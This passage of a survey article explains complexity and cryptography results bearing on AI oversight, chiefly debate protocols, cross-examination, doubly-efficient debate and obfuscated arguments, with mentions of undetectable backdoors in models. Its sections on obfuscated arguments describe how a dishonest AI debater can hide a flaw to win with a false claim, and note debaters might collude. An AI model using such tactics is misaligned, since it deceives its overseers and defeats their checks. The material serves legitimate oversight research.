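# Complexity-theoretic and cryptographic results bearing on AI oversight and interpretability

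## The concepts from complexity theory and cryptography that the results use

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and communication a problem requires, whichever program is used to solve it. Cryptography builds on this theory by treating a cipher or digital signature as secure if breaking it would take more computation than any attacker has. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. AI safety researchers have since used both fields to work out what people can and cannot check about AI systems more capable than themselves.

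Overseers may have difficulty checking a model's outputs or the model itself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle what "right" means. But it is too expensive to have experts read a whole contract for each training example. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a bank that hires a startup to train its loan model. The bank receives a file of weights and cannot test the model on every possible customer. In both cases, the overseer checks a small part and has to draw a conclusion about the whole. A theorem can establish when that inference is safe and when no efficient check will support it.

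### Turning oversight into mathematics

Complexity theorists write each question as a string of bits and call the set of strings whose answer is "yes" a language. An algorithm decides the language if it answers correctly on every string. Restricting attention to yes-or-no questions loses little generality, because an algorithm can usually find a longer answer one bit at a time by solving a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a solution that starts with 1?"

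The results model the overseer as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that on an input of length $n$ it takes at most some fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ has 31 digits. This is a crude definition of efficiency, since it includes algorithms that take $n^{50}$ steps, but it does not depend on which computer runs the algorithm.

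Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle $\mathcal{O}$, a black box that takes a question of $l$ bits and returns yes or no in a single step, because human judgement has no source code to refer to in a theorem. In a more realistic version, each answer is an independent random draw. Even that version doesn't account for a judge who grows tired or is swayed by earlier answers.

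A neural network can be written as a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. Computers store weights to finite precision, so a block of gates can do each addition, multiplication and activation in the network. A network can also imitate any circuit, because a unit that outputs $\max(0, x+y-1)$ computes the AND of two bits, and $1-x$ computes NOT. Many facts about circuits therefore carry over to networks.

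### Five complexity classes

A complexity class is a collection of languages that can be decided with a stated amount of resources. The smallest class needed here is P, the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One of them is evaluating a circuit on a given input, which an algorithm can do by computing the gates in order and reading off the value of the last one. Running a neural network once is a problem of this kind.

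NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof, called a witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$". Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but 300 variables have $2^{300}$ possible assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the checking algorithm can query an oracle for human judgement, the definition also covers problems where an AI proposes a plan with a long argument for it, provided that people could in principle check the argument in polynomially many judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such problems arguably the most important ones for oversight. There is no evident short proof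 that a 3-SAT instance has no satisfying assignment. Complements of NP problems form the class co-NP, and "this network never misbehaves on any input" has the form of a co-NP claim.

The class $\Sigma_2^p$, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains the problems of deciding whether there is an $x$ such that some easily checked condition holds for every $y$. One example is deciding whether a given circuit can be replaced by one with at most $k$ gates that computes the same function. Someone who has the right small circuit still has to show that it agrees with the original on every input. Questions about the shortest explanation of a network's output have the same form.

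A statement in which "there exists" and "for all" keep alternating can be read as a game. One player picks $x_0$, the opponent picks $y_0$, the first player picks $x_1$, and after polynomially many moves a fixed formula determines the winner. Deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy is a typical problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, regardless of time. That much memory is enough because a program can explore the tree of possible games one line of play at a time, reusing the same space.

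NEXP is larger still. Its problems have witnesses that may be exponentially long, and exponential time is allowed for checking them. One example is deciding whether a formula with $2^n$ clauses is satisfiable, given a short circuit that outputs the $i$-th clause on input $i$. A polynomial-time overseer would not have time to read the whole witness.

Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, but they have only conjectured that P is smaller than NP, and many of the hardness results about neural networks depend on that conjecture. In November 2026 Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computations that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this doesn't settle whether P is smaller than NP, because algebraic circuits could be much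 weaker than Boolean ones, so a limit on them might not apply to ordinary computers.

### Reductions and the meaning of "NP-hard"

A reduction from problem $A$ to problem $B$ is an efficiently computable function $f$ that turns each instance of $A$ into an instance of $B$ with the same answer, so $x \in A$ exactly when $f(x) \in B$. Any fast method for $B$ then gives a fast method for $A$.

A method that could always quickly determine whether a group contains $m$ people who all know one another could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. A 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses can be turned into a group with one person for each of the three entries in each clause. Two people know each other if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "$x_2$" and "not $x_2$" would. A set of $m$ mutual acquaintances then picks one entry from every clause without contradiction, which gives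 a satisfying assignment. Conversely, any satisfying assignment yields such a set.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would mean that every problem in NP is in P. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives this consequence as a better reason to believe P ≠ NP than the long record of failed attempts to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, though neither is a proof.

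NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of instances, not of any single instance. For any one formula, a program that simply prints the right answer is fast. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both correct and fast on every instance, but a correct algorithm may still be fast on most instances, on those with some helpful structure, or at the sizes people care about. An overseer who learns that checking networks is NP-hard therefore can't conclude from this whether a particular network is hard to check.

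Upper bounds can have just as little bearing on particular cases, as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) shows. ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), with an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial times $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic (2026) gave a second refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

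The refutation therefore doesn't speed up any practical computation, but it removes the premise of every theorem that assumed ETH. The conclusions of those theorems may still be true, but they need new support. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. The speed-up also doesn't extend to the rest of NP because, as Fortnow points out, the reductions from problems such as Subset Sum to 3-SAT add too many variables to preserve the gain.

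### Provers and verifiers

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak but honest verifier, who then accepts or rejects a claim. NP is the special case in which the prover sends one message, the witness, and the verifier checks it. Interaction and randomness also let the verifier check some claims for which no such witness is known.

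A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can demonstrate isomorphism by sending the relabelling. Non-isomorphism is more awkward, because $n$ points have $n!$ relabellings and the failure of any one of them proves little. The verifier can proceed as follows:

1. Flip a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs, $G_0$ or $G_1$.
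2. Shuffle the labels of the chosen graph at random and send the result, $H$, to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which graph $H$ came from, and reject the claim of non-isomorphism if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, $H$ matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of $G_0$ has exactly the same distribution as a shuffled copy of $G_1$, so $H$ carries no information about the coin and even an all-powerful prover is right only half the time. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The verifier never has to compare the graphs, because it checks each answer against its own coin flip. If the prover could see the coin, it could pass every round with a false claim.

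Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, here with certainty. Soundness means that no prover, even a cheating one, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability. In general, the probabilities of accepting true and false claims need only differ by a fixed amount, because repeating the protocol widens the gap.

Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE claim in this way with a single prover. In the proof, the verifier converts the formula to a polynomial, with multiplication in place of AND, and tests the prover's claims at random points of a large finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps around. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so the verifier almost surely catches a false claim.

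The method fails when the formula contains human judgements. A person can answer whether a clause is fair when the question is coded in zeros and ones, but has no answer when a 17 replaces one of the bits. A different proof would not fix this, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, meaning that it does not remain true when every party can consult the same black box, or oracle. Theorems on debate recover the lost power by making two provers compete.

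### Hardness on average and the cryptographic primitives

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs of each size. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because users draw their keys at random. If a cipher were hard to break only in the worst case, an attacker might still be able to read the messages of 99 users in 100.

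For some problems, worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. One example is recovering $x$ from $g^x$ in a finite group that $g$ generates. Multiplying by $g^r$ for a uniformly random $r$ turns any instance into a uniformly random one, and subtracting $r$ from its solution solves the original. An algorithm that solves random instances therefore gives a way to solve every instance. Nobody has found a comparable argument that P ≠ NP implies the average-case hardness cryptography needs.

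The notion of hiding something from every efficient test has an exact definition too. Two distributions $X$ and $Y$ are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time test $D$,

$$|\Pr[D(X)=1] - \Pr[D(Y)=1]| \le \text{negl}(n),$$

where $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The two may still be quite different objects. A pseudorandom generator stretches $n$ random bits into $2n$, and so can produce at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible strings. A test with unlimited time would try every seed and notice, but an efficient one cannot. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues apply the definition to trained models at two strengths. With black-box access the test may only query the model, whereas with white-box access it also receives the weights, the architecture and the training data. Theorems on backdoors concern tests of both kinds.

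Four cryptographic tools recur in the results:

- A one-way function is easy to compute on every input but hard to invert on the output of a random input. If one exists, then P ≠ NP.
- A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and everyone else a public key for checking the signatures. No efficient attacker can forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. One-way functions suffice to build such schemes.
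- Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of finding a secret vector $s$ from random vectors $a_i$ and slightly noisy values of the products $\langle a_i, s\rangle$ modulo a number $q$. Without the noise, school algebra finds $s$. With it, the problem appears hard even for quantum computers, and it is closely tied to problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing the function it computes, in such a way that the scrambled forms of any two equally long programs for the same function are computationally indistinguishable.

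The security of all four is conjectural, and AI systems have begun to test the conjectures. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain structured versions of LWE, whose algebraic regularities make them more efficient to use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ in the cases that matter most, which is far below exponential. The group also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the speed-up appears only when the structure's degree is extremely large, whereas deployed schemes fix it at 256, 512 or 1024. According to CIRG, attacking even the smallest standard parameters would take far more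 than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but said that the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST were not among them. Such a weakness undermines a theorem about AI if the proof relies on the specific problem that was broken, but not if it needs only some secure signature scheme to exist.

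From these materials researchers have built three kinds of result.

| Kind of result | Typical form | Question it answers for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility theorem | A protocol with completeness and soundness for a whole complexity class | What can a weak judge verify with the help of stronger, untrusted AIs? |
| Impossibility theorem | If a cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient test separates two kinds of model | Can someone tamper with a model so that no feasible inspection reveals it? |
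| Hardness reduction | A known hard problem reduces to a question about neural networks | Is there a method that verifies or explains every network efficiently? |

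## Theorems on debate between AIs with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a way to train AIs. Two debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Finally, a human judge picks the debater who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum.

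"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind, so the judge may never hear about the beaches or the weather. The full case for an answer is a tree of every possible objection and reply, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who had the better position.

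Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard whether this holds in any real setting as an empirical question, but they prove that in an idealised version of the game, the debater defending the true answer wins.

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

The idealised judge is a polynomial-time algorithm $H$, which reads the question $q$ and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 if Alice, who argues for "yes", has won. Alice chooses $x_0$, Bob chooses $x_1$, and so on for $n$ statements. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when

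$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})=1,$$

because she needs only one good move at each of her turns but has to survive every move of Bob's. With no statements, the judge works alone and can decide the problems in P. One statement from Alice gives NP, since she can supply a witness. A reply from Bob gives $\Sigma_2^p$, and each further statement adds a level to the hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

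Debate can decide only problems in PSPACE, because a polynomial amount of memory is enough to search the whole tree of possible debates.

For the other direction, take any program that uses $s$ bits of memory. The memory has at most $2^s$ possible states, so if the program ever accepts its input, it does so within $2^s$ steps. Alice claims that the program accepts, and she writes down the memory state halfway through the run. If her claim is false, either the first half of the run doesn't lead to the state she gave, or the second half doesn't lead from that state to acceptance. Bob picks a false half, Alice gives the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After $s$ rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is true, she gives the true midpoint every time, so Bob never has a false half to pick. With 100 bits of memory, 100 rounds settle a dispute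 about $2^{100}$ steps.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31. She has to say how many are below 64 and how many are above. If her two counts add up to 32, at least one must be wrong. After seven halvings, she is left defending a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only needs to add small numbers and check that $91 = 7 \times 13$.

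The relevant mathematics predates the debate proposal. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer showed that polynomial-time machines that alternate between "there exists" and "for all" decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian published results on refereed games, in which two provers with opposite aims exchange private messages with a randomised judge. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, these games decide exactly PSPACE if the provers each take one turn, simultaneously. With polynomially many turns, they decide EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The judge's ability to hide information from the provers matters, since the catalogue entry *Class Description* gives PSPACE for games in which the judge's coin flips are public. The entry lists the equality with EXP only for computations without an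 oracle.

### Why one prover is not enough for every oracle

Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, already lets a judge verify any PSPACE claim with one prover, so a second AI might seem unnecessary. The proof replaces "and" with multiplication, "not $x$" with $1-x$, and "$x$ or $y$" with $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. "For all $x$, $P(x)$" becomes $P(0)P(1)$, and "there exists" becomes $1-(1-P(0))(1-P(1))$. The value of the whole expression is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The prover claims a value $v$ and the two parties remove one quantifier at a time:

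1. The prover sends a polynomial $p(x)$, which should give the value of the rest of the expression for every $x$ in a large finite field.
2. The verifier checks that $p(0)$ and $p(1)$ combine to give $v$.
3. The verifier picks a random field element $r$, and the prover now has to defend the claim that the rest of the expression has the value $p(r)$ at $x=r$.

If $v$ is wrong, the correct polynomial would fail the check in step 2, so a cheating prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so the next claim is almost certainly false too. Extra steps keep the degrees low. When no quantifiers remain, the verifier evaluates the formula at the random point. With degree 20, a field of $2^{61}$ elements and 10,000 steps, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below one in a trillion.

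That final evaluation fails when the formula contains questions to an oracle. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that no other protocol avoids the problem, since IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE for almost all oracles.

The proof uses an oracle that holds a list of $2^n$ random bits, and the problem is to decide whether the number of ones is odd. A program can do this with very little memory by going through the list and keeping a running parity. A polynomial-time verifier can read only a tiny fraction of the list, so there is some entry that it reads with probability at most 1/3. Flipping that entry reverses the correct answer, but the prover can use the same strategy as before, and the verifier will behave differently only if it reads that entry. A verifier that accepted the true claim with probability above 2/3 would therefore accept the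 same claim after the flip, when it is false, with probability above 1/3, which is more than soundness allows.

Debate settles the same question in $n$ rounds. In each round, Alice states the parity of each half of the remaining list, and Bob picks a half where she is wrong. The judge then looks up the one entry left. Chang and colleagues also showed that a single prover can fail on co-NP claims, such as the claim that no block in a large set of blocks from the list is all ones.

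Human judgement is an oracle in these theorems, so Irving concluded that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This conclusion is a heuristic, because the theorem of Chang and colleagues concerns random oracles and human judgement is not random.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that some computations with an oracle can be verified without a second prover. No single-prover protocol works for all of them, but parity is an extreme case because changing one answer reverses the result. The paper calls a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. In one of the paper's protocols, the prover lists every question and answer in the computation and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to the list. It then proves that the computation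 accepts given those answers, and the verifier asks the oracle $2/\varepsilon$ randomly chosen questions from the list. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are false, the checks all miss them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2}$, or about 14%, and repetition lowers this probability. Otherwise, the output is correct despite any false answers. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the verifier asks 200 questions, however many the computation contains. The guarantee covers only provers that run in polynomial time.

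The single-prover method suits questions about averages and majorities better than questions about whether any flaw exists. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority. But if a contract has 500 passages that must all be right, overturning the verdict on one passage takes only half the answers about that passage, or one in 1,000 of all the answers. The verifier would then need about 2,000 queries, more than the 500 needed to ask about each passage once. In a debate, Bob would name the bad passage and the judge would read that one.

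They also give a protocol that needs only one query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The protocol could work for a database, which one can extend to a polynomial, but not for human judgement, because the query is for the oracle's value at a point in the finite field.

### Cross-examination

Ordinary debate cannot get past PSPACE because the whole transcript must have polynomial length. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), ran into a practical form of this limit when people debated physics problems. In a debate about a melting iceberg containing an air bubble, a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg's displacement" to mean that of the ice and air together or that of the ice alone, depending on which step of the argument was being challenged. A clarifying question can settle the meaning of one vague phrase, but if the argument concerns an object with exponentially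 many details, the transcript has no room to specify them all.

Their remedy, cross-examination, lets a debater question copies of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies can't communicate with each other or see what has happened since. A copy can't adjust its answer to suit the later argument, so an opponent who answers consistently has in effect committed to a table of answers, one for every possible question. The table may be exponentially large, but nobody has to write it down. If the opponent answers inconsistently, the other debater can ask several copies the same question and show the judge the contradiction.

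Barnes and colleagues report that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose a short circuit generates the $2^n$ clauses of a 3-SAT formula one at a time. Alice claims that some assignment satisfies every clause, and Bob names a clause that he says her assignment violates. The judge runs the circuit to get the clause, then asks three copies of Alice, all made before Bob spoke, for the value of a different one of its three variables. Alice wins if the three values satisfy the clause.

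If one copy saw the whole clause, it could make up values that satisfy it, even if they contradicted the values for some other clause. If each copy instead sees only the number of a variable, the copies' answers together define one assignment to all the variables. If the formula is unsatisfiable, that assignment violates some clause, which Bob can name. The argument still works with an oracle, because the judge evaluates everything on ordinary bits.

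László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that two provers who cooperate but can't communicate also reach NEXP. Their proof again relies on polynomials, and Chang and colleagues showed that the equality fails for almost all oracles. The same pattern continues up to RE, the class of problems, such as whether a given program halts, whose "yes" answers a program can eventually confirm.

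| Class | What suffices without an oracle | What suffices with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can cross-examine each other |
| RE | Two cooperating provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers into a memory of unlimited size |

The last row is mainly of mathematical interest because no real computer has unlimited memory. However, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares training proposals by the complexity class each one reaches.

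### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still read far more than a person has time for. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the bits that the judge reads. Let $f$ be a function from $n$-bit inputs to 0 or 1. One debater argues that $f(x)=0$ and the other that $f(x)=1$, and they take turns adding bits to a transcript, which can be any length. The judge follows a fixed procedure that reads $\ell$ bits of the input or transcript, and the bits already read may determine which one to read next. The debate query complexity of $f$, written $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, is the smallest $\ell$ for which the honest debater can always force the right verdict.

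If a circuit of AND and OR gates with two inputs each computes $f$, then

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(\text{size of the circuit}) + 3.$$

To prove this, let Alice argue for 0 and write down the value of every gate. Bob then writes the number of one gate. The judge reads that number and the values Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if the gate is the output gate and Alice gave it the value 1. If $f(x)=0$, Alice can write the true values and win whichever gate Bob names. If $f(x)=1$, Alice has either written 1 at the output or made a mistake at some gate, so Bob can win by naming that gate.

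For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 bits. The judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate Bob has chosen and 3 to check it.

The method also shortens other debates. Any PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-size judge, and Alice can write out the judge's computation at the end for Bob to challenge. If the judge's circuit has $n^k$ gates, the judge needs to read only $k\log_2 n + 3$ bits. Conversely, a judge who reads $a \log_2 n$ bits can only ever look at about $n^a$ different places. The debaters can skip the rounds the judge never reads, and a polynomial-size table can describe the whole judging procedure. The functions with $\mathrm{DQC}(f) = O(\log n)$ are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string for each input length.

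No judge can decide $f$ by reading far fewer bits. Each bit the judge reads can determine where it looks next, so a judge who reads $\ell$ bits has fewer than $2^\ell$ positions it could ever read. If $f$ depends on all $n$ input bits, each of them must be among those positions, so $\ell$ must exceed $\log_2 n$. Allowing the judge to flip coins and err a third of the time reduces the number of bits it must read by at most about three.

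Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but this is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the judge's circuit, and with $n^3$ gates it is 63 bits, which is still very little. More importantly, they leave open how questions to human judgement affect the count. If a gate stands for a person's answer to a question of 1,000 characters, checking that gate means reading about 8,000 bits, far more than the 20-bit address.

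The size bound also implies that if a function in NP has query complexity of at least $\log_2 n + 6$, every circuit for it needs at least $8n$ gates. In February 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best known lower bound for an explicit function at about $5n$. Proving that a judge must read even a few bits more than $\log_2 n$ for some function in NP would therefore have been a breakthrough in complexity theory.

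### What the theorems assume about debaters and judges

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and real AIs and judges differ from the ideal ones in at least three ways.

The theorems describe optimal play in a zero-sum game. The debater with the true side must want to win and play perfectly, but it doesn't have to be honest. The theorems guarantee nothing if the debaters collude or if training doesn't produce optimal play. Chen and colleagues doubt that two real models would have equal abilities and the right incentives. Barnes and colleagues suspect that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium for training to reach, because each debater has to coordinate with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy of it.

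The theorems assume that the judge never makes a mistake. Repeatedly halving the disputed part of a computation reduces a dispute about $2^{100}$ steps to a single step, so one wrong answer about that step decides the debate. A dishonest debater would steer towards questions that the judge gets wrong.

The debaters also have unlimited computing power. Bob needs it to know which half of a run of $2^{100}$ steps contains the error, which no physical computer could check. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) points out that the original framework assumes an honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps. Without that ability, the honest debater can lose to an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

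## Theorems on debate between AIs with limited computing power

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that obfuscated arguments come up in practice when the debaters have ordinary abilities. People debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics, and the study found that a dishonest debater could often build such an argument. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step was wrong.

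### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano show how to build an obfuscated argument in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a statement $P$ that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

1. $P$ is true.
2. If $P$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Together, the two claims imply $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if $P$ is false and the second if $P$ is true. Bob knows this but can only guess which claim to attack.

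Alice can then split each claim again. To defend $P$, she picks another open statement $Q$ and claims "if $Q$, then $P$" and "if $Q$ implies $P$, then $P$". If $P$ is true, both hold. If $P$ is false, the first fails when $Q$ is true and the second fails when $Q$ is false. She treats "if $P$, then $F$" in the same way. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each has a 1/4 probability of being the false one. After 20 rounds of splitting there are 1,048,576 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checked 1,000 of them at random would find it about one time in a thousand.

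The human debaters did much the same in plain English. A dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that sounded like something an honest person would say, supported the wrong answer, and had about an even chance of being true. After doing this enough times, the debater was either defending something true or had assumed so many false things that the wrong answer followed easily. Barnes and Christiano believe that such arguments exist for every physics question they studied. Irving and others had raised this possibility in theory years earlier, but nobody had shown how readily people could construct them.

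Factoring shows why the PSPACE theorem needs debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to find that the number is composite, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To win, Bob must name a range that contains one, then a smaller range within it, and so on until he has factored the number. RSA encryption is secure only if factoring such numbers is infeasible. The same game worked for counting the primes below 128 only because Bob could count them himself.

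Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a real judge, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments contained no such clue. A judge also cannot reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects a hidden flaw, because true arguments can be long too and a dishonest Bob can claim the same suspicion. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the debaters had written about 30 statements with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, so checking individual steps rarely distinguishes it from a true one.

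Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only run for polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may flip coins. A single AI could establish those claims by writing out a proof. Barnes and Christiano suggest that a judge can trust a large argument only when checking it at random would reveal a flaw. This requires the argument to be either short enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. Researchers have since developed protocols for both cases.

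### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the first approach in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. Suppose settling a question takes $T$ steps, some of which require human judgement.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Debaters with unlimited computing power can use the same rules. The new result is that an honest debater needs at most about $T \log T$ steps. An honest Bob can repeat the computation and compare it with Alice's in that many steps, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to people stays constant as $T$ grows. The theorem also covers cases where Alice has to propose her own plan, as long as she can write out a full argument for it.

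The factoring trick fails under these rules. To argue directly that a 600-digit number has no factors, Alice would have to write out about $10^{300}$ divisions. A debater who says the number is composite can write out the whole primality test.

The protocol needs few human answers because the debaters predict what people would say at each step. But people disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to treat each judgement as a random draw. Alice states a probability for each answer. To draw the answer, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the result, so neither can control it. Bob may stop the debate at any step and accuse Alice of giving a wrong probability.

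Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

A dishonest Alice could instead shift every probability by a tiny amount. Over $T$ steps, shifts of about $1/T$ can add up to a different conclusion, and the judge would need about $T^2$ answers to detect any one of them. The theorem limits this by assuming that the computation $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz. For every input $x$ and every alternative oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

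$$\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \sup_z \left|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|.$$

The condition is that the conclusion changes by less than $K$% if no human answer changes in probability by more than 1%. Alice can then reverse the result only by making an error of about $1/K$ somewhere, and the judge can detect an error of that size with about $K^2$ answers. For a computation of $T$ steps, this saves effort only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. Every such computation satisfies the condition with $K$ of about $T$, but the judge would then need about $T^2$ answers, more than if it asked every question once.

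The protocol's stated constants are also large, so even $K=1$ requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem shows how this number grows, but nobody could run the protocol with human raters at these constants.

Its main weakness is that it requires the debaters to write everything out. An AI may have learned a shortcut from its whole training set that it can apply in seconds but could justify to a person only at enormous length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up, models this with two kinds of step. If an AI answers a question in a million of its own steps, and each takes a million steps to justify to a person, the full argument has $10^{12}$ steps. The debaters could try to write out only the million AI steps, let Bob pick one, and then expand that one. But Alice can then include steps whose truth neither debater knows, which brings back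 the problem of obfuscated arguments.

The follow-up explores a countermeasure in which Bob sets Alice a problem whose answer he already knows. In the factoring case, he multiplies two primes of his choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. If the copy can't answer correctly, Alice has no basis for her claims about the original ranges. This works only if Bob can produce solved problems that look just like the ones in the debate. For some puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, producing a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one.

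### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

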